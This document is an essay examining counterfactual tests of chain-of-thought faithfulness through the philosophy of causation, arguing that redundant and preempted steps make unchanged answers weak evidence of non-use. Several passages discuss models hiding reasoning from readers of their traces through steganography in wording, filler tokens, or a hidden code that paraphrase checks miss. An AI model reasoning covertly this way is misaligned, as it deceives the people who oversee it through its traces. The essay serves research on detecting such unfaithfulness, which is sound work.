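# Causal overdetermination and preemption in counterfactual tests of reasoning faithfulness

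## Faithfulness, use and counterfactual dependence

A large language model writes text piece by piece, computing each piece from all the text before it. Given a hard question, most current models write out a series of steps before answering. These steps are called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought. Because a trace is in ordinary language, people tend to read it as an account of how the model got to its answer, and researchers have built experiments to check whether they should. In the most common kind, a researcher cuts, rewords or corrupts part of the trace, has the model answer again from the altered text, and compares the two answers. Such tests are counterfactual because they are used to find out what the answer would have been if the trace had been different.

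A change in the answer suggests that the text mattered. When the answer stays the same, researchers usually conclude that the model did not use the text, but philosophers of causation have known since the 1970s that this kind of inference can fail.

A fair amount of research depends on traces being trustworthy. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that built chains of thought into a model or a dataset also treated the trace as a way of interpreting the model. The share was higher in most fields where errors can do serious harm, such as medical AI (16 of 42 papers) and autonomous systems (17 of 27), though these counts are small.

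### Whether the model used the trace, and whether the trace is accurate

The usual definition of faithfulness comes from work on many kinds of explanation, including heat-maps of the input words that supposedly mattered most. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an interpretation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. They contrast this with plausibility, which is how convincing people find the interpretation. Their example is a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. An explanation that is convincing but false may be the worst case. They argue that asking people to rate explanations cannot test faithfulness, because ratings measure plausibility. Anyone who could see whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and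 would not need the explanation.

Jacovi and Goldberg also want faithfulness to be measured by degree. Any explanation is an approximation and loses information, so a critic who looks long enough will find some input on which it doesn't match the model's process. Because a verdict of "unfaithful" is so easy to reach, they would rather know how faithful an explanation is for a given model and task, or for a given range of inputs.

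A model uses a trace, or a step in it, when that text is an actual cause of the answer the model gave on that occasion. This is different from faithfulness, which is about whether the text is a true description. The literature often conflates the two, sometimes openly. For example, *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* describes a widely cited metric both as a measure of how much a model depends on its trace and as a proxy for faithfulness.

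The blogger nostalgebraist objects to the proxy in *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*. Nobody fully knows how a language model reaches a conclusion, so nobody can lay the trace beside the real process and compare them. What researchers can do is check whether the model's behaviour fits a simple causal scheme:

question → trace → answer

If the scheme holds, the answer is a function of the trace's text alone. nostalgebraist argues that this property is neither necessary nor sufficient for faithfulness.

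A trace can be faithful even if the answer does not depend on it. A model might settle the answer while processing the question, then write a trace that correctly reports how it did so (trace ← earlier reasoning → answer). nostalgebraist expects this on questions that are very easy for the model. Dependence on the trace is also not sufficient for faithfulness. A model could use steganography, which means hiding a message inside innocent text, to write a trace that openly argues for answer A on ground B while its wording carries a hidden argument for A on ground C. The answer may then depend on the trace alone, yet a reader would come away with the wrong reason. nostalgebraist would expect hidden messages only where training rewards them strongly enough, but a counterexample to sufficiency only needs to be possible, however rare it is.

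The same post illustrates a problem with these tests through a thought experiment. An experimenter asks someone which language is most common in Paris, then uses a machine to take control of the person's voice. The person hears themselves say that Paris is in France and that everyone in France speaks Italian. The machine switches off just before the last word of the conclusion. If the person then says "French", they are telling the truth, but the test scores the answer as unfaithful. A model that keeps its correct answer after a researcher has planted an error is in much the same position. The result shows that the model can reach the answer without the original text, but not how it reached the answer when that text was in place.

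The scheme also requires that the answer have no source apart from the trace, but a model can use its trace and draw on other things too. Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, raise a related complaint about the Biasing Features metric, which labels a trace unfaithful if it omits a hint in the prompt that affected the answer. They argue that this confuses unfaithfulness with incompleteness, because turning a computation spread across a network into a linear story always loses something. On questions that require several linked inferences, many traces that failed this metric passed others, and in some models more than half did. The other metrics are also disputable, so the finding mainly shows that the measures disagree.

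### Causes on one occasion

Use, as defined above, is a claim about a single event. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022) begins with a single-event claim, "The drought caused the famine", and a general one, "Drowsy driving causes crashes". The general claim can be true even though most drowsy drivers get home. Similarly, even if models use their traces on arithmetic, a model may not have used the fourth line of its trace on a particular sum. Test results are usually rates, such as the share of questions on which the answer changed. If 30 in 100 answers change, we can't tell from the rate alone what the trace did in the other 70.

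General causal claims such as "models use their traces" are also ambiguous. In *Causation* (1973), the philosopher David Lewis limits his theory to particular cases and notes that "events of this kind cause events of that kind" can mean at least three things: some event of the first kind causes some event of the second, every event of the second kind has a cause of the first kind, or every event of the first kind causes some event of the second.

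For particular events Lewis took up a remark of David Hume's and made it precise. Let *c* and *e* be two distinct events, both of which happened. Then:

*e* depends causally on *c* if and only if, had *c* not occurred, *e* would not have occurred.

On Lewis's account, causal dependence between events is counterfactual dependence. An event *e* depends on an event *c* if *e* would not have occurred without *c*. This conditional is true if removing both *c* and *e* departs less from what actually happened than removing *c* and keeping *e*. Lewis also ruled out reasoning backwards from an event to its causes. If a barometer had shown a higher reading, the air pressure would have been the same and the barometer would have been wrong. This rule fits trace editing well, because a researcher who overwrites step four leaves the question and the first three steps alone and does not ask what other reasoning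 might have led to a different step four.

Lewis held that if *e* depends on *c*, then *c* is a cause of *e*, but he wrote, "I reject the converse". He rejected it because causation passes along a chain of events and dependence may not, so the first event in a chain can cause the last even if the last would have happened anyway. He thought causation without dependence was scarce, but it may not be in language models. Models can answer many questions without writing any trace, and on those questions another sufficient cause of the answer is often already present. A null result is therefore a less reliable guide to whether the model used a step than it would be if such cases were scarce.

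Lewis's 1973 definition assumes determinism, but language models usually choose their words partly at random. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) gives the version he later offered for chancy events, in which *e* depends on *c* if the chance of *e* would have been much lower without *c*. A test of a model that samples its output should therefore check whether the edit made the original answer much less likely. A single new answer that matches the original is only weak evidence that it didn't.

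### Equations and interventions

Philosophers now mostly work out these conditionals with structural equations, which state how each variable in a system gets its value from its direct causes. Take two variables from Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018). *S* is 1 if Suzy throws a rock at a window and 0 if she does not. *W* is 1 if the window breaks and 0 if it stays whole. Suppose that Suzy throws, and that nothing else threatens the window:

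*S* = 1
*W* = *S*

The right side of each equation determines the left, so the throw determines the state of the window, but not the reverse. An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value by replacing its equation and leaving the others unchanged. If *S* = 0 replaces *S* = 1, the second equation gives *W* = 0, meaning the window would have stayed whole. If we instead intervene on the window, for example by putting a steel shutter in front of it, *W* = 0 replaces *W* = *S*. Suzy has still thrown, so *S* is still 1.

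*Y* counterfactually depends on *X* in a causal model if some intervention that changes *X* from its actual value also changes *Y* from its actual value. Editing a trace is an attempt at such an intervention. The language model's own computation normally determines what step four contains; the researcher replaces that content and lets the rest run as before. The Paris example suggests that real edits will sometimes substantially disturb how the rest runs.

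With a second thrower, Billy, a throw can cause the window to break even if the breaking does not depend on that throw. In symmetric overdetermination, two or more causes operate together and each would have been enough alone. For example, Suzy and Billy throw at the same moment, both rocks strike the window, and either rock alone would have broken it.

In preemption, one cause produces the effect, and a backup cause that would otherwise have produced it does not operate. For example, Suzy throws a rock and breaks the window. Billy would have thrown his rock if she had not, but he does not throw it.

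Let *B* be 1 if Billy throws, and let max(*B*, *S*) be the larger of *B* and *S*. The table adds a third case, in which Suzy's rock misses and Billy's alone causes the outcome.

| Case | Equations | Window as things went | Window after setting *S* = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both rocks hit | *S* = 1, *B* = 1, *W* = max(*B*, *S*) | Breaks | Breaks |
| Billy stands by | *S* = 1, *B* = 1 − *S*, *W* = max(*B*, *S*) | Breaks | Breaks, because *B* becomes 1 |
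| Suzy misses | *S* = 1, *B* = 1, *W* = *B* | Breaks | Breaks |

A test that only removes Suzy's throw and checks the window would give the same result in every row, even though her rock broke the glass in the middle row and her throw did nothing in the last.

Only a few philosophers deny that the preempting event in the middle row is a cause. Collins, in *Counterfactuals, Causation, and Preemption*, refutes the simplest counterfactual theory, which equates causation with dependence, using a case where Billy stands by with a rock. Collins, Hall and Paul, in *Counterfactuals and Causation*, make the same point with a diagram of five neurons, in which one neuron sets off the effect and also blocks a backup signal. The top row is more contentious. Lewis set symmetric cases aside because he had no firm opinion about them, while the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on causal models counts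 Suzy's throw as a cause there as well. So the claim that a model used each of two redundant steps needs more defence than the claim that it used one step while a backup went unused.

### The inference from an unchanged answer

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham et al., 2023), one of the founding papers on trace editing, contains the inference from a null result to non-use. Lanham and colleagues were looking for post-hoc reasoning, which they define as reasoning produced after the model's conclusion is already guaranteed. They cut traces short or added mistakes to them, and reported that models varied greatly by task, "not using CoT at all for some tasks". They were more careful about faithfulness, writing only that there is no strong reason to believe that post-hoc reasoning would be faithful.

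Older tests relied on a similar idea. Jacovi and Goldberg describe erasure, in which a researcher deletes the parts of an input that an explanation marks as most relevant and expects the model's decision to change. They trace this to an assumption, which they do not endorse, that parts of the input contribute independently. The assumption fails when two reasoning steps are each sufficient for the answer, because what one contributes depends on whether the other is present.

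For a single step in a trace, the inference runs:

1. A researcher edited the step, and the answer did not change.
2. So the answer did not counterfactually depend on the step.
3. If the model had used the step, the answer would have counterfactually depended on it. *(This premise fails.)*
4. So the model did not use the step.

Inferring line 2 from line 1 requires a good edit, one that removes what the step contributed and changes nothing else. Line 3 would be false however good the edit was, because it is the converse that Lewis rejected. In a trace, Billy's role can be played by another written step that would have been enough for the answer, or by an unwritten route, meaning computation inside the model that reaches the answer without reading the trace. In either case, a model can use a step and still give the same answer after a researcher removes it.

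## How to run the standard edits and how their results are read

Most tests that edit a reasoning trace derive from four experiments in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, a 2023 paper mostly by researchers at Anthropic. The models it tested are long out of date, but researchers still use the edits. For example, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran all four on three small open models in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*.

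Lanham and colleagues designed each edit to rule out one way a trace could be unfaithful, and did not claim that any single test proves a trace faithful. They mainly tested a 175-billion-parameter model, trained with human feedback to act as an assistant, on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. For each question they sampled 100 traces and counted each sentence as one step, which gave an average of four steps per trace. They then used a fixed prompt to ask for the single most likely answer and recorded the probability the model gave each option.

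| Edit | Change to the trace | What the model does next | Score | Usual reading of a null result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation | Keep only the first few sentences, or none | Answers at once | Share of answers that match the original | The missing steps were post-hoc |
| Inserted mistake | Replace one sentence with a faulty version and delete the rest | Writes the rest again, then answers | Share of answers that match the original | The trace was post-hoc |
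| Paraphrase | Reword the first few sentences and delete the rest | Writes the rest again, then answers | Accuracy, compared with the original trace | The wording hides nothing that the model needs |
| Filler tokens | Replace the whole trace with dots | Answers at once | Accuracy, compared with no trace | Extra computation alone does not explain the benefit of a trace |

A null result counts against the trace in the first two rows and in its favour in the last two.

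### Truncation

One of the 2023 questions is about an invented people, the Huhulians. 30% of all Huhulians own at least one television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. What percentage of all Huhulians own at least four? The options are 0.084%, 24%, 4.67%, 7.2% and 15.6%. In its four-sentence trace, the model repeats the question's figures in the first two sentences, multiplies 0.24 by 0.3 to get 7.2% in the third, and picks option D in the fourth.

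To run the truncation test, a researcher keeps none of this trace, then the first sentence, then the first two, and so on. Each time, the model has to answer without writing any more reasoning. If it still picks D after two sentences, it has done the multiplication without writing it down. After three sentences, it only has to match a figure in the text with one of the options. Picking D at that point is little evidence of whether the model reads the fourth sentence when it is there, because the third already contains enough to settle the answer.

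Lanham and colleagues plotted how often the answer matched the original against the share of the trace they kept. A task's score is the area above this curve, averaged over trace lengths and weighted by how common each length is. If no cut changed an answer, the curve would stay at 100% and the score would be 0. Higher scores mean the model needed more of the trace to reach its final answer. A score of 1 is unattainable in practice, because even random guesses among five options match the original about a fifth of the time. The researchers calculated the same area for inserted mistakes.

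| Task | Type of question | Truncation score | Mistake score | Accuracy without a trace | Accuracy with a trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA | Algebra word problems | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA | Logic, from a Chinese civil service exam | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU | Exams in 57 subjects | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| HellaSwag | Choosing how a text continues | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
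| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59% | 63% |
| OpenBookQA | Elementary science | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82% | 84% |
| ARC Challenge | Harder school science | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88% | 90% |
| ARC Easy | Easier school science | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

Including a reasoning trace changed the answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, but less than 10% on OpenBookQA and the two ARC sets. The paper treats low scores as a sign of post-hoc reasoning.

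The scores mostly fall as accuracy without a trace rises. On ARC Easy, the model got 96% right without a trace, so removing the trace could hardly change its answers, whether or not it had been using the trace. Lanham and colleagues suggest that the model may rely more on its reasoning on AQuA and LogiQA because it does poorly without it. That may be true, but the same ranking could also appear if the model used its traces equally on every task and the tasks differed only in how often it could have reached the same answers without them.

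The accuracy gain from a trace predicts these scores poorly. LogiQA has the second-highest truncation score but a gain of about one point. The traces lowered the model's accuracy on HellaSwag, yet the truncation score was the same as on MMLU, so a model can use reasoning that doesn't help it.

*Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* examines the simplest version of the test, which compares the answer after a full trace with the answer after none. The 2023 team used this version to compare models of different sizes. Weak models often gave the same letter both times because they favoured that letter, whichever option it labelled. The paper measured this habit by shuffling the options, and corrected for it. After the correction, the share of unchanged answers rose with accuracy, and a straight line accounted for 74% of the variation, so the corrected metric largely measured how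 good the models were at the questions.

### Inserted mistakes

For the second edit, a base model (one trained only to continue text) rewrites one sentence to contain an error. The researcher deletes everything after that sentence, and the tested model continues from there. In the Huhulian trace, the error changes the share of television owners with four or more sets from 24% to 20%. The model then takes 20% of 30%, gets 6%, finds no such option and picks C, 4.67%. Its answer changes from D to C, which suggests that it was not ignoring the trace.

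This example was nearly a null result. Lanham and colleagues cite it to show that when a faulty trace leads to a figure that is not among the options, the model often picks the nearest one. But option D, 7.2%, is nearer to the trace's 6% than the 4.67% the model picked. If the model had picked D, the test would have recorded an unchanged answer even though the model had carried the error through every later step. Anyone running this test on multiple-choice questions should therefore read the new text as well as the final letter.

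The edit can also fail if the base model doesn't generate a plausible mistake to insert. The researchers estimate that the model produced a plausible mistake at least 80% of the time, so up to a fifth of the insertions may be unsuitable.

The tested model may also correct a real mistake. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) argues that a correct answer after flawed reasoning isn't always a sign of unfaithfulness, though researchers generally treat it as one. If the new text explicitly changes 20% back to 24% and continues from there, the model has reached its original answer through its written reasoning. In a useful check, the paper's researchers put errors only into critical calculations and confirmed by hand that each error would make the final answer wrong if the model carried it forward.

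Regeneration can also make an edit seem to matter when it didn't. A model that picks its words partly at random can reach different answers to the same question even without an edit. For a fair comparison, the tester also keeps the original sentence, deletes what follows it and regenerates from there. Only a difference between that result and the result of regenerating after the mistake is good evidence that the mistake mattered.

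Some researchers avoid this noise by editing a step and leaving the later text in place, but the later text can then act as a backup. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, corrupted worked solutions to school maths problems, most of which ended by stating the answer. Qwen 2.5-3B, a small open model, answered 97% of the problems correctly with the solution in front of it and 6% from the question alone. Corrupting the first or middle third of the solution did not lower accuracy, while corrupting the last third cut it to 21%. Once Garcia removed the sentence that stated the answer, corrupting the last third lowered accuracy by only 4 percentage points, so the model had mostly been copying the stated answer rather than relying on the last steps. It got 40% right when the reasoning was sound but the stated answer was wrong, and 95% when the reasoning was corrupted but the stated answer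 was correct.

Yet the early steps did matter when the same model wrote its own solutions. Garcia stopped it after each step and asked for the answer. Accuracy was 1.5% before any steps, 14% after two, 27% after three and 56% after the complete solution. The early steps helped the model write the later text, and once that text existed, the model no longer needed them. So if a researcher edits an early step, keeps the answer line and gets a null result, that result can show at most that the step has little influence except through the text that follows it. Larger models depend less on the answer line. Qwen 2.5-32B followed a wrong one 1% of the time, compared with 63% for the 3B model.

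Garcia recommends that researchers confirm that the model does significantly better with the trace than with the question alone, note where the trace states the answer, and corrupt the beginning, middle and end separately. Because the first check averages over questions, a large gap shows that the model needs a trace for many of them, but not which ones it could have answered without one.

### Paraphrase and filler tokens

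The paraphrase test checks for messages hidden in the wording of a trace. A language model rewords the first few sentences without seeing the question, which is meant to keep it from adding help of its own. The tested model then writes the rest and answers. Lanham and colleagues did not reword whole traces, because the last sentences almost always state the answer and would still state it after rewording. If hidden messages made traces useful, rewording should lower accuracy. Accuracy barely changed on almost all the tasks, and the researchers concluded that the phrasing was unlikely to encode the information that improved accuracy.

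In the filler test, the researchers replaced the trace with rows of dots, up to the length of the longest trace for that question. A model does some computation for each piece of text it reads, so even meaningless text lets it do more computation before answering. If the dots had raised accuracy, the model might have been doing helpful reasoning that its trace did not reveal. They didn't raise accuracy on any task, which the researchers took as evidence against such hidden reasoning.

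Newer models can benefit from filler, as *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) warned might happen at larger scales. In *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), counting up to 50 between the question and the answer raised the open model Kimi K2's accuracy on a two-fact addition task from 27.3% to 35.6%. The effect also depends on the type of filler. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), Fibonacci numbers improved Qwen3-235B's accuracy on multiplication by 1.5%, while lists of animals or colours brought it down to nearly zero. A null result with dots is therefore weak evidence that a model cannot use any filler.

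The verdict also depends on what the filler is compared with. The 2023 team compared it with no trace and counted a null result in favour of faithfulness. Sun and colleagues compare it with the original trace and expect the answer to change if the trace was faithful, so they count a null result against faithfulness. A report that filler "had no effect" is therefore ambiguous unless it states which comparison was used.

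### How redundancy misleads in both directions

Suppose that a model has three possible sources for its answer. Let *R* be 1 if the readable content of the trace is enough for the answer, *H* be 1 if a message hidden in the wording is enough, and *U* be 1 if an unwritten route is enough. *A* is 1 if the model gives its original answer, and any one source will do:

*A* = max(*R*, *H*, *U*)

Removing the whole trace sets *R* and *H* to 0. A perfect paraphrase sets only *H* to 0. If all three sources were 1 to begin with, *A* stays at 1 after either edit. Researchers usually conclude from the truncation result that the model did not use its trace, and from the paraphrase result that the trace held no hidden message. Both conclusions can be wrong. The model may have taken its answer from the hidden message, with the readable argument as a backup, and *A* would still stay at 1 because each edit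 leaves at least one source intact.

How reassuring a paraphrase result is therefore depends on the task. On ARC Easy, the model scored 96% without any trace, so destroying a hidden message would probably not have lowered its accuracy. Traces added more than five points of accuracy on only one of the eight tasks, AQuA, so most of the evidence that the benefit does not depend on wording has to come from that task. In an appendix, Lanham and colleagues also checked how often the answer matched the original answer as they reworded more of the trace. If the trace held a hidden message, breaking it off halfway should have kept that share flat or lowered it, but the share mostly rose smoothly. The slight exceptions were six-step traces on AQuA and LogiQA, the two tasks with the highest truncation scores.

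*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) describes how even a perfect paraphrase could miss hidden reasoning. A model could reason at length in a hidden code and then write the result in plain words. Paraphrasing only after that destroys the hidden steps but preserves their result. The 2023 test is vulnerable to this because it rewords sentences that the model has already finished writing. The paper also notes that choosing a paraphraser is difficult, because a weak model might miss important content, while a strong one, such as a copy of the tested model, might help hide the reasoning.

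Lanham and colleagues wrote that reasoning can be post-hoc yet faithful, or unfaithful without being post-hoc. They had no ground truth about how the model reasoned, so they could not check their verdicts or work out how much weight each of the four tests deserved.

Later evidence suggests that the tests don't all measure the same thing. Sun and colleagues trained models to score better on one edit, then checked their scores on the other three. Those scores improved in 45 of 72 comparisons on OpenBookQA and 51 of 72 on LogiQA. That is better than chance, but less often than one would hope if all four tests measured a single property.

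### Scoring confidence instead of answers

A test that only compares answers records no change if an edit lowers the probability of the original answer from 99% to 55%. Sun and colleagues instead take the original answer's probability before the edit and subtract its probability after.

Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, work with logits, the raw scores that a model gives to each possible next piece of text before it turns them into probabilities. They start with a trace that led to a correct answer and corrupt one step, for example by changing "15 × 2 = 30" to "15 × 2 = 32". They delete all later steps and ask for the answer at once. The model's margin is the highest logit of any correct answer minus the highest logit of anything else, divided by the typical spread of that model's logits so that different models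 are comparable. The score is the percentage of the margin that the model loses:

score = 100 × (*M*<sub>clean</sub> − *M*<sub>corrupt</sub>) / |*M*<sub>clean</sub>|

Here *M*<sub>clean</sub> is the margin with the original trace and *M*<sub>corrupt</sub> is the margin after the edit. A score of 0 means the edit left the margin unchanged, and 100 means the edit reduced it to zero. A negative score means the edit increased the margin in favor of the correct answer.

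| Model | School maths (GSM8K) | Logic puzzles (PrOntoQA) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7 | 20.6 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 96.1 | 84.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 61.5 | −52.5 |

Gemma answered 99% of the logic puzzles correctly despite its score of −52.5. A score that negative means that the text considerably affected the model's confidence, but in the opposite direction from the one expected. Ye and colleagues conclude that Gemma's reasoning on these puzzles was a post-hoc rationalisation, causally disconnected from the answer, but a disconnected trace would score about 0.

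They also average the scores by position in the trace and call the step with the highest average, excluding the first step, the reasoning horizon. They describe it as the point where active reasoning gives way to post-hoc formatting, and put it 70–85% of the way through a trace. But the horizon falls within that range in only three of the nine combinations of model and task they list, and in two it is the last step.

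Redundancy could also explain why scores drop late in a trace. When a researcher corrupts the seventh of eight steps, the first six are still intact and may already be enough for the answer. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that a low score could mean either that the model relies little on a step or that the earlier steps were already sufficient. The difference hardly matters for shortening traces, one use they propose, because the last steps can be removed if the answer stays the same without them, but it matters a great deal for determining whether the model used those steps when it had them.

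Many researchers still treat necessity as the test of genuine reasoning. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) uses it to distinguish genuine reasoning from post-hoc rationalisation. Barez, Wu and colleagues, in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, the 2025 paper that counted how often researchers treat traces as explanations, call a trace causal if modifying or removing its steps would change the answer. They recommend that researchers validate traces causally before trusting them, and suggest three ways to do it:

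- Omit or paraphrase individual steps and see whether the answer changes.
- Train a second model to tell traces that the tested model used from plausible ones that it did not.
- Swap or disable the internal activity associated with each step.

Edited text may be unlike anything the model saw in training, so a change in the answer may come from the strangeness of the text. A causal trace can also be unfaithful, because it may leave out other things that influenced the answer.

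Barez and colleagues' definition also equates causation with dependence, so it leaves out any step that had a backup. They acknowledge that a model can have several internal routes to the same result, and that one can take over when another fails. Yet when a model in their example still answers 12 for the square root of 144 after the step "144 = 12 × 12" is deleted, they conclude that it was not relying on that step. The model may well have relied on the step until it was deleted, and then used another route. (They credit the example to Lanham and colleagues, whose paper does not contain it.)

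## When several written steps would each have been enough

A trace often contains the same result more than once because the model works it out and then goes over it again. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) looked at five reasoning models on five benchmarks and located the first step at which a model's trial answer matched its final one. Between 41% and 52% of the reasoning text came after that step. If the later text works out the answer again, the trace contains two derivations of it, and deleting either one may leave the final answer unchanged.

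### A product worked out twice

Suppose a model has to multiply 4,817 by 263 and writes two steps before answering:

1. 4,817 × 263 = 1,266,871.
2. Check: 4,800 × 263 + 17 × 263 = 1,262,400 + 4,471 = 1,266,871.

This example assumes that the model cannot find the product without written working, which a tester would have to confirm for the model in question. According to *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, most models solve over 90% of three-digit multiplications without written working, but even the leading models cannot solve five-digit ones that way. The multiplication here falls between the two.

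Let *S*<sub>1</sub> be 1 if the first calculation is in the trace, *S*<sub>2</sub> be 1 if the check is, and *A* be 1 if the model answers 1,266,871. Either step is enough:

*A* = *S*<sub>1</sub> or *S*<sub>2</sub>

| Steps left in the trace | *S*<sub>1</sub> | *S*<sub>2</sub> | *A* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the check | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the first calculation | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

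By assumption, the model could get the product only from these two steps. A researcher who deletes one step at a time never tests the case in the last row and gets two null results. The usual reading of those results, that the model used neither step and so ignored its trace, is therefore wrong.

Whether each step is a cause on its own is less clear. In *Causation As Influence* (2000), Lewis allows two verdicts on a symmetric case. Either each candidate is a cause, or neither is but the two together are. He rules out calling only one of them a cause, because nothing favors one over the other. On either verdict the model used its trace, so the uncertainty affects only claims about particular steps.

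Deletion alone can't establish that a case is symmetric. Lewis describes a sergeant and a major who both shout "Advance!" at their soldiers, who obey the higher rank when orders conflict. Either order alone would have been enough, but Lewis holds that the soldiers advance because of the major. A model might likewise always take the last figure in its trace, as Garcia's small model mostly did. The check would then be the only cause of the answer, and the table above would look the same. To test for this, a researcher could put different products in the two steps and see which one the model gives as its answer.

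### A score that counts redundancy as decoration

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, deleted single steps on a large scale. They tested 16 models on up to six tasks: judging whether a review is positive, school maths (GSM8K), sorting news by topic, and questions on medicine, common sense and science. They split each trace into sentences and treated each sentence as a step. For every step they ran two probes:

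- **Necessity:** show the model the question and all the other steps, and see whether the answer changes.
- **Sufficiency:** show the model the question and only this step, and see whether the original answer comes back.

They also shuffled each trace's steps three times. A six-step trace takes about 15 probes, and a full evaluation costs one or two dollars per model and task. The method doesn't require access to a model's internals, so they could include commercial models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

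Necessity is the share of steps whose removal changes the answer, and sufficiency is the share that recover the answer alone. The two combine into one score:

score = necessity × (1 − sufficiency)

A score of 1 means that every step is necessary and none is enough alone. Basu and Chakraborty treat this as genuine reasoning and a score near 0 as a sign that the answer was fixed whatever the trace said. They give these results for GSM8K, among others:

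| Model | Necessity | Sufficiency | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 1.4% | 90.9% | 0.001 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.6% | 93.4% | 0.002 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.8% | 88.7% | 0.005 |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.8% | 80.3% | 0.017 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.7% | 35.8% | 0.345 |
| o4-mini | 87.5% | 1.7% | 0.860 |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 92.5% | 6.7% | 0.863 |

The multiplication trace has a necessity of 0 and a sufficiency of 1, so its score is 0 × (1 − 1) = 0. Redundancy lowers the score in two ways, because removing one copy of a step changes nothing and each copy is enough alone.

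Kimi-K2.5, a trillion-parameter model, shows the same pattern. It got 2% of the maths problems right when asked for the answer alone and 96% with a trace. If those figures are sound, it depended heavily on its trace, yet it has the lowest score in the table.

Basu and Chakraborty acknowledge that a model with redundant pathways "would appear decorative even if it genuinely reasons through multiple routes", but they try to show that such redundancy is implausible. Suppose a model has *k* independent routes to the answer, each sufficient. Removing one step disrupts at most 1/*k* of the routes, so necessity should be at most 1/*k*. GPT-5.4's necessity on the reviews was 0.1%, so they infer at least 1,000 separate routes to a verdict of "positive" or "negative", which would be absurd.

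If necessity is at most 1/*k* for *k* routes, then *k* is at most 1/necessity. A necessity of 0.1% therefore allows any number of routes up to 1,000, and doesn't show that there are many. Two complete routes are enough to bring necessity to 0, because deleting a step from one leaves the other intact and the answer stays the same.

They also offer a proof that measured necessity equals the average causal effect of the steps. But they define a step's causal effect as the difference made by removing it while all the other steps stay in place. That is counterfactual dependence, so the proof can't show that a step without such an effect went unused.

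### Why a duplicate adds no information

Another of their definitions has the same limitation. It measures how much a step tells us about the answer once we know the question and all the other steps. If *Q* is the question and *H* is the remaining uncertainty about the answer in bits, the first calculation adds

*I* = *H*(*A* | *Q*, *S*<sub>2</sub>) − *H*(*A* | *Q*, *S*<sub>1</sub>, *S*<sub>2</sub>)

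where *A*, *S*<sub>1</sub> and *S*<sub>2</sub> now stand for the product given in the answer and in each step. Imagine that the model attempts the sum many times and is unreliable, so that its first calculation yields one of eight products equally often. The check always repeats that product, and the model gives it as the answer.

| What we know | Uncertainty about the answer |
|---|---|
| Question only | 3 bits |
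| Question and first calculation | 0 bits |
| Question and check | 0 bits |
| Question and both steps | 0 bits |

Whichever step we read first removes all 3 bits of uncertainty, leaving none for the second to remove. The formula treats every step as the one read second, so it gives 0 − 0 = 0 for both, although together they settle the answer. Basu and Chakraborty show that reasoning is not decorative if every step adds information. That may well be right, but the model can still have used a step that adds nothing beyond the others.

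### What accuracy without a trace can settle

Both probes leave the question in view. A model that can answer from the question alone will therefore pass the sufficiency probe with almost any sentence, and its necessity will be close to 0 as well. So the score cannot separate a trace that contains the answer twice from one that the model ignores. The difference shows up only when the whole trace is gone:

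| Kind of trace | Accuracy without it | Necessity | Sufficiency | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chain in which each step supplies something new | Low | High | Low | Near 1 |
| The same result written twice | Low | Near 0 | Near 1 | Near 0 |
| Text that the model ignores | High | Near 0 | Near 1 | Near 0 |

As with ARC Easy, high accuracy without a trace does not prove that the model ignored it.

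Basu and Chakraborty do make this comparison. They call a case genuine if the trace adds more than 20 points of accuracy and necessity is above 20%, scaffolding if the trace adds that much but necessity is lower, and decoration if neither figure exceeds its threshold. Of 22 model-task combinations, 7 were genuine, 6 scaffolding and 9 decoration. Kimi on GSM8K is their main example of scaffolding.

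Cases of symmetric overdetermination would be classified as scaffolding, but the proposed explanation for scaffolding is different. It is that the steps are interchangeable and the model benefits from the structure of the trace, not its content. Shuffling the steps changed only 1.5% of Kimi's answers on GSM8K, which fits that explanation.

It fits redundancy equally well. The two steps in the multiplication are also interchangeable, because they have the same content. That content stays in the trace whether one sentence is deleted or all of them are shuffled. A more direct test would replace every step with a sentence of the same form from another problem. If accuracy held, structure would be enough. Counting to 50 improved the related Kimi K2's score by only about 8 points, on a different task, so it would be surprising if structure alone added 94.

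### Whether the 94 points are real

The gain itself is doubtful, because Kimi was right only 3% of the time when asked to judge reviews without a trace. With only two possible verdicts, a model that understood the instructions and guessed would be right about half the time. Basu and Chakraborty suspected a formatting problem and tried three direct prompts, two with stricter instructions about the output. Kimi scored 0% with each, and they concluded that it could not answer without reasoning. But 0% is even further below chance, so it is more likely that the replies contained no verdict their software could read. The 2% on maths may have the same cause.

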